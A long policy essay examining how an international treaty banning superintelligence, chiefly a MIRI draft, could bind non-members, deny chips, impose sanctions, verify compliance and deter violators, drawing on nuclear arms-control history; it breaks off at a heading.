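International law has no legislature, so states take on most of their obligations by agreeing to them. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. If 190 countries signed a treaty outlawing superintelligence and one declined, that country would not violate the treaty by building it.

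A rule can also become binding as custom, when states generally follow it and regard it as law. That usually takes time, and a state that objects persistently from the start can generally escape the rule. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging example. It has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it, and the nuclear powers deny that it has created any custom that binds them.

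States can also leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave after the one day remaining in the notice period.

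Only the United Nations Security Council can impose duties on nearly every state at once, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. It can also make general rules, as it did in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could order every state, including those that had refused to sign a treaty, to forbid large training runs.

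Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could therefore each block any measure against themselves or an ally. The Council is most useful against a smaller state that holds out after the great powers have agreed.

Even a binding order from the UN Security Council may have little effect. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and Russia both voted for the resolution. North Korea ignored it and went on building bombs, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

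### What the MIRI draft asks of members

The MIRI draft avoids the problem of consent by placing the duties on its members. Article I requires each member to prevent the development of superintelligence at home and to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent it in states outside the treaty (in the version on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book). A member that dislikes a sanctions campaign may stand aside but may not undermine it by selling the target what others withhold. Only members may own chips or factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

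States will argue over what counts as "reasonable." Members promise to take their disputes through a process in Article XI, which is meant to avoid needless protective action. The draft uses that term for everything from sanctions to military attack. A state outside the treaty has made no such promise and may have no right to a hearing, even though it would badly need one if it were wrongly accused of running a secret project.

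Article XV makes leaving slower than it is under the NPT. A departing state must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and its other means of building a superintelligence, and it remains exposed to protective action if it races to build one afterwards. But a government that leaves because it wants to build a superintelligence has little reason to spend a year dismantling its equipment. The draft also has each member gather its chips into a few supervised sites on its own territory, which makes them easy for inspectors to watch but also easy for the government to take over.

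The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, accepts that states outside the treaty could do harm without building a superintelligence themselves. Members would have to pay for gathering intelligence on every such state, which would be expensive for small countries. A member could secretly move its research to a country where nobody inspects. Companies outside the treaty could undercut companies that pay to comply, and the complying companies would then lobby their own governments against joining.

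Research is the most serious of these problems. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that today takes a prohibited training run of 10^24 operations would then take 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no report. A single state outside the treaty could therefore defeat the limits everywhere by publishing its discoveries. MIRI replies that a state with few chips would need many years to make that much progress. This is plausible, since the threefold rate comes from an entire industry with enormous computing power, but a lucky discovery could shorten that time.

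Researchers can move to these states as well. The draft's research ban applies to members' citizens abroad, so an engineer who left to continue prohibited work would risk arrest on returning. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. For now, AI talent tends to move to the United States. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian attributes this to better pay, more computing power and the chance to work at the frontier. An American ban would end the frontier work and most of the need for computing power, so the figure is weak evidence of where these researchers would go afterwards.

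### Benefits for joining

MIRI would first offer these states rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for work such as medical research, and richer members would give poorer ones money and technical advice. Scher and colleagues add security as a possible benefit. The United States and China would pay most of the monitoring costs in the first years, so a small country could join later at lower cost.

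The NPT rests on a similar bargain. Countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries accepted. But India got much of the benefit without ever joining, even though it had tested a bomb in 1974. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, with strong American backing, agreed to trade with India for civilian purposes. Countries have less reason to join a treaty for its rewards if they are large enough to negotiate for them separately.

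The reward may also be worth less for AI than it was for nuclear power. An outsider could keep using models whose weights are already public, and would lack only the number of chips needed to run them cheaply for a whole economy. The main reward is therefore access to computing power, and its value depends on how well the coalition keeps chips from outsiders.

### Denial of chips

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. According to the MIRI team, American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the necessary memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off outside states at every step. The chips those states already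 had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

The United States has been testing part of this plan on China since October 2022, when it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers still brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server maker over a larger alleged scheme, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The defendants allegedly set up dummy machines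 to fool auditors.

Though small compared with the millions of chips that Nvidia sells, these quantities are large relative to the limits in the MIRI draft. If one H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and 140,000 would reach it in about two. At the price that MIRI used, about $31,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, which would take a little over two days. Smuggled chips usually end up with many different buyers, so somebody would have to gather them for a single run. Still, a coalition that enforced its controls only as well as the United States did in 2024 could not rely on them to keep an outsider below that limit. Aguirre's much higher cap of 10^27 would be easier to enforce, since 140,000 chips would take nearly three months to reach it and 10,000 would take about three years.

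A state outside the treaty might also rent chips it cannot buy. Ahmed reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese firms. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors to check who is using the coalition's own data centres and for what.

China is probably a harder case than the ones MIRI has in mind. It has a large chip industry, long borders and thousands of trading companies, and its government does not regard chip smuggling as its problem. If China joined the coalition, the largest destination for smuggled chips would become one of the enforcers. Most other countries have no chip industry of their own to rely on instead of smuggling.

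The controls have also depended on the government that runs them. In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced its seizures of chips, including Nvidia's H200, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. A treaty might make such reversals harder, but only for a government that wants to stay in it.

Nobody can separate the effect of the controls on China from the effects of other events. Ahmed counts the controls among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind, while The Business Times reports that DeepSeek's progress raises questions about how useful the controls are. China's lag of several months fits the view that a shortage of chips slows a determined country without stopping it. In MIRI's plan, the shortage would give the other pressures time to work.

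### Sanctions

If rewards and shortages fail, MIRI would turn to trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans. These need no consent from the target. A state is generally free to stop trading with another. Trade agreements limit that freedom but make exceptions for security. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, so that companies there could not profit from looser rules.

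The MIRI team offers the treatment of North Korea as a model, since most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on it after it left the NPT. This is a strange choice, because North Korea tested its first bomb less than four years after leaving and has kept its weapons despite the sanctions. Other states outside the NPT were punished less. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when both tested bombs in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, and the United States, its closest ally, has not punished it for having one.

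The successes are easier to overlook. American pressure led South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their defence, to abandon secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly as a threat. States that depend on American trade or protection tend not to start a weapons programme, so sanctions fall mostly on governments that had already decided to endure them. That supports MIRI's expectation that most countries with many AI chips could be brought into the treaty, because they depend heavily on the United States, China or both.

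Nuclear weapons have spread far less under the NPT than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine do today. But four of those nine armed themselves outside the treaty. That could be too many exceptions for a treaty on superintelligence, since the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

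Sanctions are also slow. They took years to take effect in every nuclear case, but building a bomb took years too. A country that already had a large data centre could exceed the MIRI training limit in hours. One run at that level would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence, but the country could keep training. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present AI, and they accept that there would be much less warning as a result.

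### Would a state that understood the danger refuse?

MIRI's main answer is that few governments would want to stay out of the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a leader who understood the danger would see building superintelligence as suicide and would want the treaty enforced. It suggests that people who imagine a defector have in mind a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Even such a leader might hesitate if the United States, China, Russia and other powers all made clear that they would treat the project as a threat to their lives.

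North Korea also appears here, as a state that built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world but has never used them. This comparison weakens the argument. A government can own a nuclear bomb for decades without setting it off, and owning it gives the government protection. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists, so what matters is whether states refrain from building one, and North Korea did not refrain from building nuclear weapons.

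MIRI's argument also depends on leaders believing that catastrophe is nearly certain. Many researchers put the chance at around 10%, and a leader who accepts that figure has roughly the view that MIRI dismisses as a misunderstanding. Some governments will also distrust the warning, since the country telling them to stop may be ahead in AI development. MIRI is probably right that shared fear would do more than sanctions to hold a coalition together, but it has not shown that current evidence would produce that fear in every government that matters.

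### Where lawyers and governments stand

Some international lawyers want to begin without waiting for a treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent legal work between countries. Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, tried this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he and other experts started the Oxford Process. The group published statements, each signed by more than 100 specialists, on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. Koh told an audience at Harvard Law School that official efforts to develop such norms had all reached stalemate. The group now plans to take up AI.

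Statements of this kind are quick to produce, and they can show that a state already has duties, such as preventing serious harm to its neighbours from its own territory. Those duties might bind even a government that had signed nothing new. But the statements cannot set a threshold such as 10^24 operations or provide inspectors to check it, which is why Miotti and MIRI want a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and audit. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls for a new institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

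Others doubt that law is the right instrument. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) grants that international governance of AI may be desirable, but treats whether international law should provide it as a separate and less obvious question. The nuclear record lends some support to this doubt. When a great power wanted a small ally to stop pursuing nuclear weapons, private pressure often worked without the treaty, and the treaty did not stop states that were determined to go ahead. But it did give the rest of the world a common rule and a system of inspection, and private pressure would have been much less effective if nobody had agreed on what counted as a violation.

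Governments are far from agreeing on a ban. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to enforce this request.

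Talks between the United States and China matter more, because MIRI's coalition begins with those two. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The U.S. Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. These accounts report no commitment by either country to limit training.

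In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, although American debate usually casts it as the country that would refuse a treaty. Proposing an institution falls far short of accepting a ban, and China would presumably want one that suited it. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

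If the United States stayed outside the treaty, most of the pressures in MIRI's plan would fail. The coalition would have to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them, and the Security Council could not act over an American veto.

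## Detecting forbidden projects, large and small

Even if the United States and China both joined a ban on superintelligence, each would suspect the other of secretly continuing to develop it. A treaty therefore needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Members would also want to monitor countries that never joined, where they could not send inspectors.

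A large AI project is hard to hide because so much of it is physical. A factory has to make the chips and somebody has to buy them. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the building needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Builders, technicians and researchers know roughly what the place is for, and any of them might talk. Algorithms and data leave far fewer traces, so most plans for verification start with the chips.

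Verification can be useful without catching everything. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and aim to raise the cost of cheating by orders of magnitude. Their example is a forbidden training run that takes more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. That would give spies, inspectors and informers more time to notice it.

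### Finding the chips that already exist

Sales records are the best place to start. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU* and think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A government that gathered 1% of those in one place could reach 10^24 operations, which the MIRI draft prohibits, in little more than a day if the chips were as fast as H100s.

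An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located data centres holding 15% of the total. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign visible from above. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A smaller site can use cooling equipment that attracts no attention.

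| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What an observer could see | When MIRI would have it monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Power lines and cooling on an industrial scale | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
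| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing | Year 2 |

A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A cheat who has to use 1,000 hidden chips instead of 100,000 needs 100 times as long to do the same computation, which is roughly the slowdown Scher and Thiergart want. Reaching MIRI's limit would still take only twelve days instead of three hours, while reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations would take 32 years instead of four months. Small hidden sites are therefore a much greater threat to a low limit than to a high one.

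Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100 H100s, and so do many ordinary businesses. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power much as data centres do. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. A cheating government might also control the electricity company whose records would reveal the cheating.

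Inside its own borders, a government has better tools than satellites. It can order owners to report their chips, question technicians who install cooling systems, buy up unwanted hardware, and have police pose as black-market dealers. Even so, MIRI's timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters. This contradicts the draft agreement, which gives members 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100s.

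Foreign inspectors cannot do most of this, and they worry that the government itself is cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were deliberately hiding it.

The MIRI draft lets members request a challenge inspection of a building they suspect. The host country then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but no country has ever requested one.

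### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. There is a precedent in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to be stationed outside each other's missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

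Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would halt at any factory they could not monitor. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today, because nobody could secretly build a factory for leading chips. It would become less reliable if developers could make do with simpler chips, which need a smaller factory.

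### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can have the owner switch them off and make sure they stay off. This needs no new technology. But the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish chips running an existing model for customers from chips training a new one.

One way to do this resembles a financial audit. The data centre lists every job its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the list. The owner must then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours on H100s. A centre with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of its work. A forbidden run at Aguirre's cap would occupy the whole centre for nearly four months, so even a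 careless audit would probably find it. Before using this method, the two sides would also have to build a separate computer that both trust not to leak the code.

Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A single group of 128 H100s could still perform 10^24 operations in about three months.

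The most ambitious idea is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip to check its work, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way around the checks.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready each method is. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, spying or protecting whistleblowers, but report that controls built into the chips lack even working prototypes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, though these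 may fail if few people know the secret or if those people lie well. They think the technical methods could probably be made reliable, but that a determined state would get round them for now. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort.

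The largest gaps concern deliberate evasion. If developers get better at training one model across distant sites, many small data centres could do the work of a large one, and inspectors would have to watch them all. An operator might also disguise a forbidden job so that its power use looked normal. Scher and colleagues think it would be even harder to check that a finished model is not doing forbidden research, and their draft mostly leaves that problem for later.

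### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much inspection is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would have required on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year on Soviet territory. The United States, which had once asked for about twenty, wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation, and the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy.

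They never closed the gap. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where checking would have required inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Scientists have since built a network of about 300 sensor stations, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes as a main means of detecting nuclear tests. Although better instruments have helped with the technical problem, political obstacles remain, and a complete test ban that opened for signature in 1996 has still not come into force.

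Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects similar trouble over AI. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information shows how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and perhaps which buildings are used for military work. Better analysis both eases and worsens the problem, because software that can spot a forbidden run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

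Opponents of a treaty can also exploit any remaining doubt. In the 1960s they pointed out that a nuclear explosion in a large enough cavern would produce a much weaker signal. This was true, although nobody knew how practical such a test would be. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to describe every imaginable evasion as proof that inspectors cannot enforce the treaty.

Daley thinks these problems feed one another. A country that fears spying shares less information, which leaves the other side less certain. The other side's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a country followed the rule and lets that country check exactly what information it shared. He also wants both sides to test such equipment together before they settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists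 did this for the test ban, but it took two decades.

Daley envisions a modest agreement in which both countries keep developing AI and declare their largest training runs. A full ban might ease the problem a little, since neither side would have a next model to protect. But military data centres would still have secrets, and the MIRI draft would require more than Daley's agreement, including all the code and data for medium-sized runs.

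The compromise of 1963, which left underground tests out of the treaty, would also be riskier for AI. Governments could accept it because one more test was not a catastrophe. The MIRI draft similarly exempts clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, which is safe only as long as so few chips cannot do anything dangerous.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. The best-known example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its members promised not to develop or keep biological weapons, but nobody had the right to check whether they complied.

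The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its offensive programme, even though the United States had already given up its own. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, described the programme to the British after he defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

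This history is discouraging for any plan that relies on whistleblowers, since so many people kept the secret for so long. It is less relevant to large data centres, which are harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. A laboratory needs little electricity and can look just like a vaccine plant, whereas 100,000 AI chips need a lot of electricity and are hard to mistake for anything else. A project with 100 chips would be at least as easy to hide as a laboratory.

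Treaties with inspectors have a better record of finding cheats than of stopping them. In the early 1990s the IAEA found signs that North Korea had secretly produced plutonium. When it demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and that Russia stopped allowing nuclear arms inspections in 2023. Other governments knew about these problems and had time to respond, but they might have much less time with AI. As Daley points out, finding a forbidden training run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to be a warning.

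### A threshold that shrinks

All these methods get weaker if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Suppose a job takes N chips today, and the computing it needs falls threefold a year, the average rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After t years the same job, done in the same time, takes N ÷ 3^t chips. A job for 16 H100s fits on one chip when 3^t = 16:

t = ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

A job that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 after two years, which is near the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. After a little over six years, it would fit in a shipping container. The treaty's officials could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch tens of thousands of data centres instead of about a thousand, and eventually computers in people's homes.

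The MIRI draft restricts research largely so that forbidden projects will still need large buildings, which inspectors can look for. Enforcing these restrictions means inspectors must also watch researchers, who are harder to observe. The draft proposes interviews with people who used to work on forbidden topics, checks on where they work now, and auditors inside some organisations.

Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to keep track of AI researchers' jobs because only a few hundred people are probably critical to frontier development. That may be true of the present approach to AI, which needs large teams and many chips. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach, and about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Tracking jobs would also do little about research done by AI agents.

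The threefold rate may already be out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

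Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has also begun to fall faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts it at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but that later models have improved greatly.

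A company can lower a model's loss by using more computing or by using computing more efficiently, and only greater efficiency makes a ban harder to enforce. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The same post mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement.

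Progress also comes from companies using more chips, so a doubled pace of progress does not mean that computing needs are falling twice as fast. If efficiency gains had also doubled in pace, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nine each year, and a job that now takes 16 chips would fit on one in about 15 months.

The limit in the MIRI draft has therefore grown weaker while governments discuss whether to adopt one. Even at the old threefold rate, a run of 10^24 operations would now achieve what took about 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3. A treaty signed today would need a lower limit to give the same protection. Progress should slow once a ban stopped the industry's research, but any further progress would build on the advances the industry had already made.

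### Small groups and total surveillance

If a few people with ordinary computers could build a superintelligence, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. Nick Bostrom considered this kind of danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though his argument concerns technology in general.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would have used one, whatever the punishment. Scientists can't undo such a discovery, and they may not recognise the danger until they have made it.

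Bostrom argues that present societies could not survive a discovery like that, because the police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law in private, and no authority can reliably stop states from harming the whole world. To be safe, civilisation would need preventive policing so thorough that hardly anybody could carry out a forbidden act, which would probably require watching nearly everyone. It would also need effective global governance, because a single country that refused to watch its people could undo the work of the rest.

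Bostrom describes what the policing might look like. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimated that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $1.2 trillion a year. He does not recommend building the system now, and he acknowledges that surveillance and global governance carry serious dangers.

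The obvious danger is tyranny, because a government that could detect every forbidden experiment could also monitor every opposition meeting. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past dictatorships, partly because its people would have no freer neighbours to compare it with. Global surveillance would give such a government the tools it needed to stay in power, and nobody outside could help remove it. People who think permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction might reasonably prefer to accept the risks of the technology.

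It is also doubtful that the cameras would work against AI research. Mixing chemicals for a bomb looks different from cooking dinner, but somebody writing a dangerous training program looks like any other programmer. The system would have to understand the code on every screen, so it would need to be very capable AI itself.

MIRI does not want anything like Bostrom's system. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a ban adopted now would be no more invasive for most people than controls on nuclear weapons technology, because leading AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips. It suggests that if research continues, people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years, so on this view an early ban is a way to avoid mass surveillance.

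Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the central chip sites and the tracking of researchers. They reply that racing would concentrate power much more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control it and could gain an unmatched economic and military advantage. Scher and colleagues propose to limit abuse by defining official powers narrowly, making their use public and having several countries share control. Baker and colleagues would likewise confine verification to very large computing sites and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

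The reply is persuasive if somebody can control a superintelligence. MIRI thinks nobody can with present methods, in which case the danger from racing is extinction, not dictatorship. Either way, MIRI can argue that a narrow ban is less risky than racing. The two risks are much closer if the ban has to last for decades while the number of chips needed keeps falling, because enforcement would then spread from data centres to private computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor. They accept that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

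## Deterring a project by threatening force

Inspectors and spies can find a forbidden project, but they cannot stop it. If the government behind it continues despite sanctions, other governments can still try deterrence, which means preventing an act by credibly threatening consequences. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but if it fails, the government that made it must either fight or back down in public.

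### What a working threat needs

During the Cold War, NATO threatened to fight if Soviet forces invaded West Germany. Both sides could see the border, and NATO had the armies and nuclear weapons to respond. The threat was believable because American soldiers stationed in West Germany would have been among the first to die. Soviet leaders could also be fairly confident that NATO would not attack if they stayed on their own side.

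A working threat therefore needs a line both sides can see, the means to act, the target's belief that the threatener will act, and safety for those who comply. People often forget the last condition, which the economist Thomas Schelling stressed in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who expects to live if he stops.

David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft agreement, gives a longer checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He adds that nobody should be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, that the threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and that the target's leaders must care about losses at all.

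AI projects meet these conditions unevenly. A company that trains a slightly better model crosses no line that other countries can see, unlike an army crossing a border. A treaty can set an exact limit on computation, such as 10^24 operations, but satellites can't check it because they show only the building and its cooling equipment. The most visible line to cross is probably keeping inspectors out of a large cluster of chips. The means to carry out a threat are easier to find, at least against large data centres, which cannot move.

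Making the other side believe the threat is harder. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer even limited Soviet attacks with nuclear weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, revisits Henry Kissinger's 1957 objection that a threat lacks credibility if carrying it out risks Armageddon. The same objection applies to anyone who threatens a nuclear-armed country over a data centre.

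Compliance has a poor record of keeping states safe. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own bombs. With AI, the state making the threat also has to refrain from building a superintelligence itself. If the United States forced China to stop and then built one, China's compliance would have put it in the position it feared.

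### A treaty backed by airstrikes

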